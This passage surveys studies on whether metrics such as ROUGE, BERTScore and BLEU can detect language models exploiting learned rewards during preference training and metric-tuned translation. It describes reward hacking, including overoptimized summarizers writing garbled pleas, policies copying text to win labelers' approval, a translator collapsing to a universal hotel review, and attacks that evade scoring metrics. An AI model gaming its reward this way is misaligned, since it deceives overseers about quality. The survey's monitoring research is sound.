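BERTScore gives credit for paraphrase, so one might expect it to hold up better than ROUGE under drift. In most of the comparisons its advantage is small. The figures from Wang, Liang and colleagues below are summary-level rank correlations for ROUGE-1, and the rest are system-level values of $\tau$ for ROUGE-L:

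| Study | Human rating | ROUGE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liang and colleagues | Relevance, SummEval | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Wang, Liang and colleagues | Coherence, SummEval | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues | Relevance, CNN/DM | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues | Relevance, XSum | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Xu and colleagues | Relevance, original references | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Xu and colleagues | Relevance, references by Qwen | 0.64 | 0.73 |

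BERTScore tracks human judgment better than ROUGE when the reference summaries are good. When they are poor, it mostly measures similarity to a poor summary, though with a more sophisticated method. In the GPT-3 comparison, it ranked the systems in the same order as ROUGE.

BERTScore's results also depend heavily on settings. On SummEval's relevance ratings, Fabbri and colleagues report a system-level $\tau$ of 0.43 using 11 references, Xu and colleagues report 0.45 using only the original reference, and Deutsch and colleagues report 0.77. The choice between precision and recall can matter even more. For factual consistency, Fabbri and colleagues found 0.66 for recall, −0.19 for precision, and 0.04 for the usual $F$ score. Reporting "BERTScore" without the version therefore omits a detail that could reverse the conclusion.

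Correlation studies have another weakness as evidence about monitoring, because they show how a metric behaves on the errors that ordinary systems make, and an exploiting policy may make different ones. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* recommends that researchers begin with a more basic test, in which they deliberately damage human-written summaries and check whether the metric detects the damage.

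In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), He, Zhang and colleagues created many kinds of synthetic error and checked whether each one lowered metric scores in proportion to the damage. BERTScore was unreliable on truncated summaries. If a reward model overrates short outputs, a policy could learn to cut its summaries short, and BERTScore might barely fall.

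Gross failures are easier to catch. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a small model called LiteLlama summarized a football report by repeating a sentence about the referee, and its BERTScore was 40.8, while a competent summary got 70.1. But a third model's summary still got 66.6, even though it wrongly had Phil Foden scoring twice in the last minute. Metrics like BERTScore will probably catch a policy that collapses into repetition but miss one that becomes fluent and slightly wrong. A reward model that can't check facts is likely to encourage that second kind of failure.

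Text can even score well on reference metrics without being a summary. Mu and Lim, in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring* (2022), built systems whose outputs were not readable summaries but were competitive with good summarizers on ROUGE and BERTScore, and beat the best summarizers of the time on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. A simple trigger string outscored every summarizer on BERTScore. Mu and Lim were searching for such text, but training doesn't particularly push a policy toward it unless the metric is part of the reward or is used to select checkpoints.

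## Summarizers trained on human and AI preferences

The studies of separate systems don't show how a reference metric changes while a single policy trains on preferences. Stiennon and colleagues offer the most detailed evidence, because they recorded a learned reward, human preferences and ROUGE in one project, though not always for the same policies. Their policies summarized Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The reference summary for each post was the "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) that the poster had added.

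### Too much optimization

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against the same 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, varying the KL coefficient $\beta$, to find out how hard they could optimize against the reward model before it stopped being useful. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the references. The reward model's scores also predict how often each policy's summaries should be preferred to the references.

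With a strong penalty, people liked the summaries better than before. As the penalty weakened, the predicted win rate kept rising, but the actual win rate peaked and then fell, so higher reward eventually went with lower human preference.

The overoptimized policy whose samples Stiennon and colleagues published had drifted to a KL distance of 250 from the starting model. The policies in the main experiments finished at about 14 (for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy) and 18 (for the 1.3-billion one). Even at a distance of 14, a typical output is about a million times as likely under the policy as under the starting model.

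They give no ROUGE curve for this sweep, so nobody can read off whether ROUGE would have fallen when human preference did. But the published samples come with their references, and ROUGE-1 is easy to compute by hand. In one case the reference states that a 28-year-old man in San Jose would like to learn gymnastics. The overoptimized summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends in a profane plea for a change of policy. The reference has 17 words and the output has 34. They share two words, "gymnastics" and "and" ("28yo" does not match "28"):

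$$R = \frac{2}{17} = 0.12, \qquad P = \frac{2}{34} = 0.06, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\cdot 2}{17+34} = 0.08$$

The next three samples in the list score 0.08, 0.15 and 0.05 by the same count.

For comparison, here are six summaries of another post, with the labelers' overall ratings. The poster forgot to give her boss at one job her schedule from the other, and so got no shifts that week. The reference has 33 words. (The scores are hand counts that ignore punctuation and treat "job" and "jobs" as different words.)

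| Summary | Words | Shared with reference | ROUGE-1 $F_1$ | Rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B preference-trained policy | 35 | 17 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 6.7B preference-trained policy | 33 | 15 | 0.45 | 5 |
| 6.7B supervised model | 27 | 11 | 0.37 | 3 |
| The post's title | 8 | 6 | 0.29 | 2 |
| 6.7B pretrained model | 11 | 5 | 0.23 | 2 |
| First two sentences of the post | 51 | 6 | 0.14 | 3 |

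ROUGE does well here. The supervised summary, which has the poster scheduled for the wrong week, scores lower than both preference-trained ones. ROUGE does less well on a third post, about a boyfriend who plays too many video games, where three summaries that all got 7 out of 7 have ROUGE scores of 0.35, 0.38 and 0.47. One match is accidental, because ROUGE matches the "on" in "hours on end" with the "on" in "focus more on school."

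Single summaries are noisy, but a fall from around 0.4 to around 0.1 across thousands of posts would be obvious, so ROUGE would almost certainly have caught this policy once it had collapsed. So would anyone who read a few of its outputs, or a script that searched for repeated phrases, since the published samples all contain "negatively effecting."

Earlier detection is harder. If healthy summaries average 0.40 ROUGE-1 and collapsed ones average 0.09, a policy that collapses on a tenth of posts lowers the average by only 3 points. Collapse on about 16% of posts would produce the 5-point gap that Deutsch and colleagues consider fairly reliable when comparing systems. A policy also probably doesn't jump straight from good summaries to gibberish. Human preference peaked at a much smaller KL distance than 250, and a developer would want to stop there, but the summaries may still have looked quite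 normal at that point.

### Better summaries, lower ROUGE

The policies from the main experiments were clearly better than the models they started from. People preferred the 1.3B policy's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times the size. The 6.7B policy received a perfect 7 for overall quality on 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the 6.7B supervised model. The policies learned to write longer summaries, which accounts for about a third of the difference in preference between the two 6.7B models, but most of the improvement remains after correcting for length.

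The models' slightly lower ROUGE scores come from text generated at temperature 0, where the models always pick the most likely next token. The human evaluations also used temperature 0, so all the measurements were taken on the same policies, and the lower scores are a false alarm.

At higher temperatures, where the models sample more randomly, the order reversed and the preference-trained policies had higher ROUGE scores than the supervised models. This is probably because preference training concentrates a policy's probability on fewer outputs, so extra randomness harms it less. With the same weights and references, ROUGE can signal a problem at one temperature and not at another. Developers who log ROUGE on the policy's samples during training and then compute it at temperature 0 for a report could easily get conflicting results.

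ROUGE agreed with human ratings when Stiennon and colleagues applied the Reddit-trained models to CNN/DM news articles. The preference-trained policies beat the Reddit-trained supervised models on both measures, with human ratings of 5.25 against 4.41 out of 7 at the 6.7B size. Length may explain part of this agreement. The policy's summaries averaged 175 characters, the supervised model's 127 and the references 314, so the policy had more room to match the references' words.

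### Two summaries from the same policy

Stiennon and colleagues also tested whether ROUGE could pick the better of two summaries. To keep differences between policies out of the comparison, both summaries of a pair came from the same policy at the same temperature. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each method made the same choice as a labeler, with standard errors:

| Source of both summaries | Another labeler | 6.7B reward model | ROUGE | Picking the longer one |
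|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised | 68.6 ± 1.7 | 70.8 ± 1.8 | 57.7 ± 1.3 | 54.4 ± 1.3 |
| 6.7B supervised | 70.8 ± 2.6 | 69.7 ± 1.1 | 56.9 ± 0.6 | 56.9 ± 0.6 |
| 6.7B preference-trained | 60.4 ± 5.9 | 62.3 ± 2.1 | 49.9 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 2.2 |

ROUGE did no better than chance on the preference-trained policy's summaries, while the reward model still did better. Stiennon and colleagues take this as a sign that ROUGE stops tracking quality as models improve.

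But the labelers also agreed less with each other on these pairs. When two summaries are nearly equal in quality, labels become noisier and every method's score drops toward 50%. This might explain the result even if ROUGE didn't get any worse.

Suppose one summary in each pair is truly better, each labeler picks it with probability $a$, and ROUGE picks it with probability $q$, all independently. Write $A$ for the agreement between two labelers and $R$ for the agreement between ROUGE and a labeler. Then

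$$2A - 1 = (2a-1)^2, \qquad 2R - 1 = (2a-1)(2q-1)$$

If only the labelers' accuracy $a$ changes between the 6.7B supervised model and the 6.7B policy, then $2R-1$ should shrink by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(0.604)-1}{2(0.708)-1}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.208}{0.416}} \approx 0.71$$

This predicts that agreement with the labelers drops from 69.7% to 63.9% for the reward model and from 56.9% to 54.9% for ROUGE. The reward model's actual agreement was 62.3%, so noisier labels are enough to explain its decline. ROUGE's actual agreement was 49.9%, about five points below the prediction. The labelers' 60.4% is very uncertain, but even if the true value were one standard error lower, the prediction for ROUGE would still be about 53%. So ROUGE probably did become less informative on these summaries, although the evidence is weaker than a fall from 57% to 50% suggests. The prediction is also crude because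 it ignores that some pairs are much harder than others.

Length offers a partial explanation. On pairs from the 6.7B supervised model, the longer summary had the higher ROUGE score 60% of the time, and labelers also tended to choose the longer one. This may account for some of the agreement between ROUGE and the labelers. On pairs from the preference-trained policy, the longer summary had the higher ROUGE score only 50% of the time, perhaps because these summaries were already near the length limit and extra words no longer helped them match a shorter reference. Labelers still tended to choose the longer one, so word count predicted their choices better than ROUGE did.

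The 49.9% figure is a summary-level result, so it provides little evidence about a monitor that plots average ROUGE across checkpoints. The overoptimized policy would have a far lower average than the healthy one even if ROUGE were useless for ranking the healthy policy's own summaries. The temperature results are more relevant to such a monitor because they compare averages, and they show that the average can also move in the wrong direction.

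### Choosing summaries by ROUGE

Another way to test a metric is to optimize for it and see what people think of the result. *Best-of-N* sampling does this by generating $N$ summaries of a post and keeping the one that scores highest on the metric. It involves no training, and the KL distance from the original model has an exact formula, $\ln N - (N-1)/N$. Even the largest $N$ that Stiennon and colleagues tried, 2,048, gives a distance of only 6.6.

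"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" compared ROUGE with three reward models as the score for selecting among samples from the 1.3B supervised model. Selecting by ROUGE improved the summaries at first, which fits with its 57% agreement with human labelers on summaries of that kind. But human preference peaked earlier and at a substantially lower level than with any of the reward models, and heavier selection by ROUGE then made the summaries worse.

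Such a ceiling is unsurprising. A copy of the reference summary would get a perfect ROUGE score but win only half of its comparisons with the reference, while the preference-trained policies won more than half of theirs.

These results matter for developers who choose a checkpoint by its ROUGE score. Choosing among ten checkpoints is much weaker selection than choosing among 2,048 samples, so it's unlikely to do much harm by itself. But it will tend to favor checkpoints from before the policy's summaries became better than the reference summaries.

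Stiennon and colleagues report that, at the same average reward, best-of-N and reinforcement learning gave summaries of similar quality, but reinforcement learning reached that reward at a larger KL distance. This complicates the use of KL distance as a danger signal, because a limit that works for one method may not suit the other.

### Errors that hardly change the words

A policy can exploit its reward without writing strange text. For example, its summary might swap two people's roles, as when an invented reference is "My sister lent my roommate 200 dollars and wants it back," and the output is "My roommate lent my sister 200 dollars and wants it back." The two contain the same words, so ROUGE-1 is 1.00. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L are also very high, at 0.80 and 0.82, even though the output has the debt backward.

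Stiennon and colleagues ran this test on their reward models by reversing the roles in real summaries. The 1.3B model scored the original higher about 93% of the time, and the 6.7B model about 97%. For this type of error, the learned reward is the better check, and ROUGE-1 adds nothing to it. The same is true for shuffled sentences, because shuffling usually lowered the reward but has little effect on ROUGE.

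ROUGE is useful for detecting exploitation if it catches the reward model's mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues found two possible mistakes, one of which involves length. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7B reward model scored the improved version higher less than two thirds of the time, while other people chose it about 76% of the time.

The other is a habit of asking for advice. About two thirds of the posts in the dataset come from relationship forums, where people often end by asking what to do. Stiennon and colleagues took reference summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The 1.3B reward model scored the altered version higher about 66% of the time, and the 6.7B model only about 25% of the time.

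A policy trained against the smaller model could exploit this by ending every summary with the question. Adding the question to the 6.7B policy's summary of the schedule post raises its ROUGE $F_1$ from 0.45 to 0.46, because "should" occurs in the reference. If none of the four words had matched, $F_1$ would have fallen to 0.43. In a dataset full of requests for advice, the average effect could be close to zero, in which case ROUGE would not detect the exploitation.

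Most samples from the overoptimized policy end with a garbled plea for help. This looks like an extreme form of the same bias, although that policy was trained against an earlier version of the reward model. If so, the exploitation may have begun with an unnecessary question that barely affected ROUGE, long before the summaries turned into gibberish.

### When the labelers reward the wrong thing

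So far "exploitation" has meant taking advantage of a reward model's errors about what people prefer. An earlier project had a different problem. Its reward model learned what the labelers wanted, but the labelers weren't judging what the researchers had in mind. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained 774-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and CNN/DM articles. Labelers picked the best of four summaries, up to 60,000 times per dataset, and the team kept retraining the reward model on the policy's newest outputs.

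Their main policy started from the pretrained model and was trained without reference summaries. For comparison, they trained a supervised model on the references and also applied preference training to that model. In the table, ROUGE is the average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L on a scale of 0 to 100. The human figures give the share of posts or articles for which people preferred the main policy's summary to the one in that row. To measure accuracy, the researchers themselves checked 30 summaries per dataset.

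| System | ROUGE, Reddit / CNN/DM | Main policy preferred, Reddit / CNN/DM | Accurate summaries out of 30, Reddit / CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 10.6 / 20.6 | 96% / 91% | 6 / 6 |
| Supervised model | 11.9 / 31.1 | 97% / 80% | 8 / 19 |
| Supervised, then preference-trained | 12.5 / 31.6 | 80% / 74% | 11 / 20 |
| Main policy | 11.2 / 28.7 | – | 26 / 29 |
| First three sentences | 11.8 / 31.6 | 45% / 40% | – |

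The main policy scored higher than its own starting point on both ROUGE and human approval. It scored lower on ROUGE than the supervised model, but labelers still preferred it by a wide margin. A developer could therefore report either a rise or a fall in ROUGE for the same policy, depending on the baseline.

The results also provide a small test of the idea, from the correlation studies, that reference metrics work better among similar systems. Ziegler and colleagues compared the main policy with three variants trained in the same way, two with fewer labels and one whose reward model saw only the starting model's outputs. Across two datasets, the policy with the higher ROUGE score won the human vote in five of the six comparisons. In the four comparisons with models trained on the references, the system with the higher ROUGE score lost the human vote every time. Ziegler and colleagues warn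 that results varied considerably between training runs, so five out of six is encouraging but weak evidence.

The main policy had learned to copy whole sentences from the source text, and these made up 98% of its sentences on CNN/DM and 71% on Reddit. Copying is an easy way to stay accurate, and the accuracy counts show a real gain. But the labelers also preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written references 96% of the time on Reddit, which worried Ziegler and colleagues. They had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying, so some labelers may have used copied text as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. The following year, Stiennon and colleagues described these summaries as high-quality to the labelers but fairly low-quality to the researchers.

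If the labelers' judgment is right, ROUGE gave a false alarm by scoring the policy below the supervised model. If the researchers' judgment is right, the policy was partly exploiting the labelers, and ROUGE failed to detect it because the policy's score rose during training. ROUGE was also poorly suited to detecting copying. On CNN/DM, copying the first three sentences of the article gave the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores of any system that Ziegler and colleagues ran.

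The share of copied text would have revealed the problem immediately, and it can be computed without references. Stiennon and colleagues measured a version of it after they began giving labelers more detailed instructions and regular feedback and checking labelers' choices against their own. Their 6.7B policy copied slightly less than the supervised model it started from (46% against 49%, measured by word pairs that occur in the same order in the post).

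### Runs that logged ROUGE without human ratings

Later researchers have often reported ROUGE after preference training without asking people to rate the outputs, which makes a fall in ROUGE hard to interpret. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) evaluated reward models by the ROUGE scores of the policies trained against them. They drew four sets of 2,000 comparisons from the Reddit data of Stiennon and colleagues: those on which labelers agreed most, those on which they agreed least, a spread of agreement levels, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set, then a small summarizer against each reward model.

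The set with a spread of agreement levels led to the highest ROUGE scores before what Gooding and Mansoor call overfitting set in, and the low-agreement set led to the lowest. One would expect ROUGE to rise and then fall if the policy were exploiting its reward, but also if it first learned the task and then drifted from the references' wording. These two explanations can't be distinguished without a reward curve or human ratings of the summaries.

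Their other results give some reason for caution about using ROUGE as the judge. They scored the SummEval summaries with each reward model and computed its system-level $\tau$ with the expert ratings. The reward model trained on the spread reached 0.54 for coherence and 0.74 for relevance, compared with 0.25 and 0.41 for ROUGE-1. ROUGE-1 was better on factual consistency, at 0.53 against 0.35. The reward model trained on low-agreement comparisons did worse than ROUGE-1 on all four qualities.

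This suggests, as a rough rule, that a fall in ROUGE is worth taking seriously when the reward model is weak, as with the low-agreement set, because ROUGE was more accurate to begin with. A strong reward model starts out more accurate than ROUGE. That may reverse once the policy has found enough of the reward model's errors, but published correlations can't show when that happens.

An experiment on question answering has the same gap in its evidence. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, Xu and Zubiaga (2025) trained the language model Llama-7B to answer Stack Exchange questions, first on example answers and then with reinforcement learning against a reward model. The second stage lowered ROUGE-1 from 0.193 to 0.179 and BERTScore from 0.810 to 0.803, and every other version of the two metrics also fell. They attribute the lower ROUGE scores to the policy's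 shift toward human preferences, which reduced its overlap with the reference answers.

That is plausible, but exploitation would produce the same result. Their evidence that preference training improved quality comes from an AI judge's evaluation of different models on a different task. The untrained Llama-7B also had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores on the Stack Exchange questions, ahead of the model trained on example answers. If even supervised training on the right kind of answer can lower ROUGE, a further drop of 1.4 points is weak evidence of either improvement or exploitation.

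### Summarizers trained on AI feedback

*Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to what the question requires, because it reports both reference metrics and human ratings for the same policies. Song and colleagues collected summaries from 13 models across seven kinds of text, from news and medical papers to meetings and everyday conversations. They had AI judges rate the summaries and used the ratings to form 92,000 pairs of a chosen and a rejected summary for each type of feedback. They then trained Llama 3 8B on each set of pairs with DPO.

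The sets differed in the quality of the judging. In the simplest, an 8-billion-parameter judge gave each summary one score from 1 to 5. In the next, a 70-billion-parameter judge did the same. In the third, the larger judge gave separate scores for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. In the last, it checked each sentence for errors and checked whether the summary included each key fact. For the human ratings, annotators made similar checks of sentences and key facts in summaries of 70 documents.

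| Policy | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore ($F$) | Human faithfulness | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before DPO | 0.453 | 0.231 | 0.854 | 0.902 | 0.774 |
| 8B judge, one score | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.853 | 0.868 | 0.787 |
| 70B judge, one score | 0.480 | 0.257 | 0.856 | 0.947 | 0.820 |
| 70B judge, three scores | 0.419 | 0.231 | 0.856 | 0.925 | 0.819 |
| 70B judge, sentences and facts | 0.474 | 0.234 | 0.857 | 0.980 | 0.879 |

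All four policies improved on the average human rating, but ROUGE-1 rose for two of them and fell for the other two. The policy trained on three separate scores had the largest drop, 3.4 points. Annotators rated its summaries as more faithful, complete and concise than the starting model's, so the drop is a clear false alarm.

After training on the small judge's feedback, the policy's average rose because its summaries became more complete and concise, but they also became less faithful. This loss of faithfulness from training on a poor judge is a mild version of what a monitor should catch. ROUGE-1 fell by 1.8 points, which could count as a correct warning about faithfulness. But ROUGE-L rose by 0.9 points on the same summaries, and ROUGE-1 fell by more for the policy that had become more faithful.

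BERTScore ranged only from 0.853 to 0.857 across the policies, and Song and colleagues reasonably see no significant difference between them on either BERTScore or ROUGE-1. Still, the small differences in BERTScore agree surprisingly well with the human ratings. BERTScore was lowest for the policy trained by the small judge and highest for the one that people liked best. Including the untrained Llama 3 70B, which they also evaluated, 13 pairs of systems had different BERTScores, and in 12 of them the system with the higher BERTScore also had the higher human average. The exception was the pair made up of the starting model and the policy that had lost faithfulness. ROUGE-1 agreed with the human averages on 9 of 15 pairs.

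This could be luck, since the differences are as small as one unit in the last reported digit, there are only six systems, and the human ratings cover few documents. Even so, small changes in raw BERTScore can be meaningful. Using BERTScore this way would require knowing how much it varies between training runs that differ only in random seed, which Song and colleagues don't report.

None of the four DPO policies is a case of outright exploitation, since people rated all of them above the starting model overall. A fifth policy, trained with reinforcement learning, may be one. Song and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the best of the four sets of pairs and optimized the same Llama 3 8B against it, for five times as many steps as with DPO. An AI judge rated the resulting summaries below the starting model's on all three qualities, and the average fell from 0.632 to 0.619. DPO on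 the same pairs had raised it to 0.735. Song and colleagues suspect that the reward model was not accurate enough. They report ROUGE, BERTScore and human ratings for the four DPO policies but not for this one.

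## Translation systems optimized for a learned metric

Machine translation offers experiments in which the reward is a published metric. *Learned metrics* are models trained to predict how people would rate a translation. They resemble reward models, except that most also take a reference translation as input. When a developer optimizes a translation system for such a metric, it becomes the learned reward, and BLEU can serve as the outside check. Anyone can compute a dozen of these metrics on the same outputs, and several teams also paid people to rate the translations.

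### Training on BLEURT

*Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) examines whether tuning a model to the metric BLEURT improves its translations or only teaches it to exploit flaws in the metric. BLEURT is a version of BERT trained first to predict automatic scores, including BLEU, for synthetic sentence pairs, and then to predict human ratings from WMT, the yearly machine translation competition.

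For each source sentence, the translation model proposed ten candidates and BLEURT scored them. Training used only the best candidate $y^+$ and the worst, $y^-$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\Big(0,\ \alpha\big[R(y^+) - R(y^-)\big] - s(y^+) + s(y^-)\Big)$$

Here $R$ is the BLEURT score, $s$ is the translation model's own score for a candidate, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The loss reaches zero once the model scores the better candidate higher by a margin proportional to the gap in BLEURT. Like DPO, this method trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, but it uses a metric to pick the pairs.

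| Language pair | BLEU, before → after | BLEURT, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| German–English | 30.21 → 28.94 | 0.167 → 0.195 |
| Romanian–English | 34.11 → 34.17 | 0.069 → 0.077 |
| Russian–English | 34.20 → 33.07 | 0.086 → 0.155 |
| Japanese–English | 28.81 → 20.75 | 0.154 → 0.202 |

BLEURT and BLEU diverged in three of the four language pairs. The drop in BLEU followed the amount of rewording more closely than it followed the gain in BLEURT. Russian–English gained the most BLEURT but lost only about one point of BLEU, and the tuned model's translations differed from the original model's by an average of 4.3 tokens per sentence. The average difference was 4.7 tokens for German–English and 12.3 for Japanese–English.

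For every language pair except Romanian–English, Shu and colleagues had crowd workers compare the models, with 50 tasks per pair of models and three workers per task. The workers chose the better translation for adequacy (whether the meaning is right), fluency, and coverage (whether anything is missing). These are the percentages of tasks that the BLEURT-tuned model won and lost against the original by majority vote, with the rest being ties:

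| Language pair | Adequacy, won / lost | Fluency, won / lost | Coverage, won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 21 / 19 | 17 / 20 | 23 / 12 |
| Russian–English | 26 / 19 | 22 / 22 | 25 / 18 |
| Japanese–English | 26 / 29 | 24 / 22 | 22 / 20 |
| Combined | 24 / 22 | 21 / 21 | 23 / 17 |

Coverage came out ahead in all three language pairs, but the combined figures amount to roughly 35 wins and 26 losses. Tossing a coin 61 times gives a split at least that uneven about three times in ten, so the result is not the clear sign of improvement that Shu and colleagues see. In Japanese–English, where BLEU fell most, adequacy had only one or two more losses than wins. BLEU therefore fell eight points with no detectable change in quality, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate gain or loss.

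Another comparison also suggests that the data are very noisy. Models tuned to BLEU beat the originals on adequacy by 26% to 16%, a wider margin than the BLEURT-tuned models had. Yet when workers compared the two kinds of tuned model directly, the BLEURT-tuned ones won by 27% to 23%.

The workers also judged mainly against the reference translations, because few of them could read the source languages. An error in a reference could therefore distort BLEU, BLEURT and the workers' judgments alike. Relying on references probably also disadvantages a system whose wording has moved away from them, so the Japanese–English result may understate the tuned model's quality.

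Shu and colleagues sampled 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen by at least 0.3 while smoothed BLEU had fallen by at least 3%. They judged 25 of them better than the original model's translation, 10 about the same and 5 worse. If each fall in BLEU counts as an alarm, 25 of the 40 alarms were false. The other 15 were correct in that quality did not improve, but it got worse in only 5 of them.

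Most of the improvements were in word choice. For example, where one reference has "recent scientific achievements," the original model wrote "modern scientific breakthroughs" and the tuned model wrote "latest scientific breakthroughs." Neither "modern" nor "latest" matches "recent," so BLEU gives no credit for the better choice. But the sample contained only large BLEURT gains, where a useful metric should be right most often, and the people who built the system also judged the translations.

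### When training on BLEURT collapsed

Shu and colleagues conclude that their training did more than hack the metric. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) got a very different result in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*. They used a newer version of BLEURT and a different training method, which shifts probability toward whichever of twelve candidate translations score well. On English–German, BLEURT rose by 15% and BLEU fell to zero.

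The model had learned to produce text that BLEURT scores highly whatever the reference says. It translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences as the same garbled German hotel review, which praises the location and the staff, and another 386 as a nearly identical one. BLEURT gives this review a score of 0.87 even when the reference is "123." Yan and colleagues attribute this output to the many hotel reviews in the training data, which made such sentences easy for the model to produce.

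Almost any check would have caught this. BERTScore and another learned metric, COMET, collapsed along with BLEU. The variety of the outputs, which a developer can measure without references, also collapsed. The entropy of the output sentences was 6.58 bits, about the same as if the model had used 96 sentences equally often. The entropy of the reference translations was 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences.

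The two results may be compatible, because Shu and colleagues only tested translation into English. In the three into-English directions that Yan and colleagues tested, tuning to BLEURT did no such harm, and COMET rose too. The harm appeared in translation from English, so a developer who had checked BLEURT only on English output would have had little warning of it. The runs from English also took longer to reach their highest BLEURT score (5,750 steps for English–German, compared with 100 to 550 for the into-English runs), so the amount of optimization may matter as well as the language.

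Yan and colleagues also tuned English–German models to COMET and to two versions of a metric called UniTE. BLEU fell by 15%, 32% and 39%, without any sign of collapse, and they regard COMET and UniTE as more robust than BLEURT. They collected no human ratings, so these falls could reflect better wording, mild exploitation or both. The 28% fall in the Japanese–English experiment is in the same range, and falls of this size are harder to interpret than a fall to zero.

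### Choosing translations with a metric

Developers can also optimize translations for a metric by best-of-N sampling, without any training. If the metric needs a reference, the usual method is *minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding*, which uses the model's own samples in place of references:

1. Draw $N$ translations $y_1,\dots,y_N$ of the source sentence from the model.
2. Score each one against every sample with the metric $u$, as if that sample were the reference.
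3. Average each translation's scores and keep the translation with the highest average.

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y_i}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} u(y_i, y_j)$$

Suppose the samples are "The hotel is near the station," "The hotel is close to the station" and "The hostel has a station," and the metric gives 0.9 to the first two compared with each other, 0.4 to the first and third, 0.3 to the second and third, and 1 to any sentence compared with itself. The averages are 0.77, 0.73 and 0.57, so the method keeps the first. A mistranslation that appears only once usually loses because it resembles few of the other samples, but one that many samples share can win.

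Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, tested this with 1,000 samples per sentence, which takes a million comparisons for each one. Professional translators marked the errors in the results, with most minor errors counting as 1 and major errors as 5, so a lower score is better. For English–German:

| Translation | BLEU | BLEURT | Expert error score |
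|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search (the usual method) | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.66 |
| A second human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.39 |

Choosing translations by BLEURT lowered BLEU by 8.9 points, but it also reduced the error score by 18%, a statistically significant improvement. This is stronger evidence of a false alarm from BLEU than the crowd workers' votes, because professionals did the rating. In German–English, BLEU fell from 33.1 to 28.4 and the error score improved from 0.345 to 0.272, although the improvement may be due to chance.

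The human translation in the last row has a fifth as many errors as beam search, but its BLEU score is 2.8 points lower. A check that treats a drop in BLEU as a warning would therefore flag a professional translation if someone else wrote the reference. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) attributes much of the problem to references written in a single style. With other types of reference, automatic scores could agree well with human ratings even for strong systems. Reference summaries also tend to be written in a single style.

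Freitag and colleagues also ran versions that made the translations worse. In one, they took the samples from a smaller model. In two others, they replaced MBR with best-of-N sampling by COMET-QE, a learned metric that compares a translation with the source sentence and needs no reference. Professional translators graded these English–German outputs from 0 to 6, with higher being better:

| Samples from | Chosen by | Score used for choosing | BLEU | Expert grade |
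|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | BLEURT | 71.6 → 79.0 | 34.3 → 25.4 | 4.47 → 4.67 |
| Small model | BLEURT | 69.7 → 70.5 | 32.2 → 21.8 | 4.31 → 3.55 |
| Large model | COMET-QE (2020) | 36.0 → 60.6 | 34.3 → 20.1 | 4.47 → 4.05 |
| Large model | COMET-QE (2021) | 10.9 → 12.8 | 34.3 → 15.2 | 4.47 → 3.44 |

In every row the reward rose and BLEU fell, but the translations got better in one row and worse in three. The two BLEURT rows differ only in the model that supplied the samples. BLEU fell by similar amounts in both, 8.9 and 10.4 points, but quality rose in one and dropped sharply in the other. The small model's samples were probably too poor to stand in for references.

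The COMET-QE rows have the largest falls in BLEU, and in those rows the method sometimes picked translations unrelated to the source sentence, so very large falls seem more worrying. But a cutoff separating the good case from the bad ones would have to lie between 8.9 and 10.4 points, and four cases are too few to set one. The gain in BLEURT separates the first two rows better, at 7.4 points against 0.8, but the 2020 version of COMET-QE shows that a large gain in reward doesn't guarantee quality either.

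### When the monitor shares the reward's errors

BLEU gives false alarms, so monitoring with a second learned metric is an appealing alternative. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested this common practice in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They drew 128 translations of each sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, in 14 language pairs, and used many different metrics to choose among them. Experts then rated the results for 400 passages in each of six of those pairs.

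One of the metrics was MetricX-QE, which uses no reference. The table compares its choices with greedy decoding (temperature 0):

| Metric | Greedy decoding | Chosen by MetricX-QE |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.90 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| COMET22 | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| BLEURT | 77.3 | 75.6 |
| BLEU (by sentence) | 26.4 | 17.6 |

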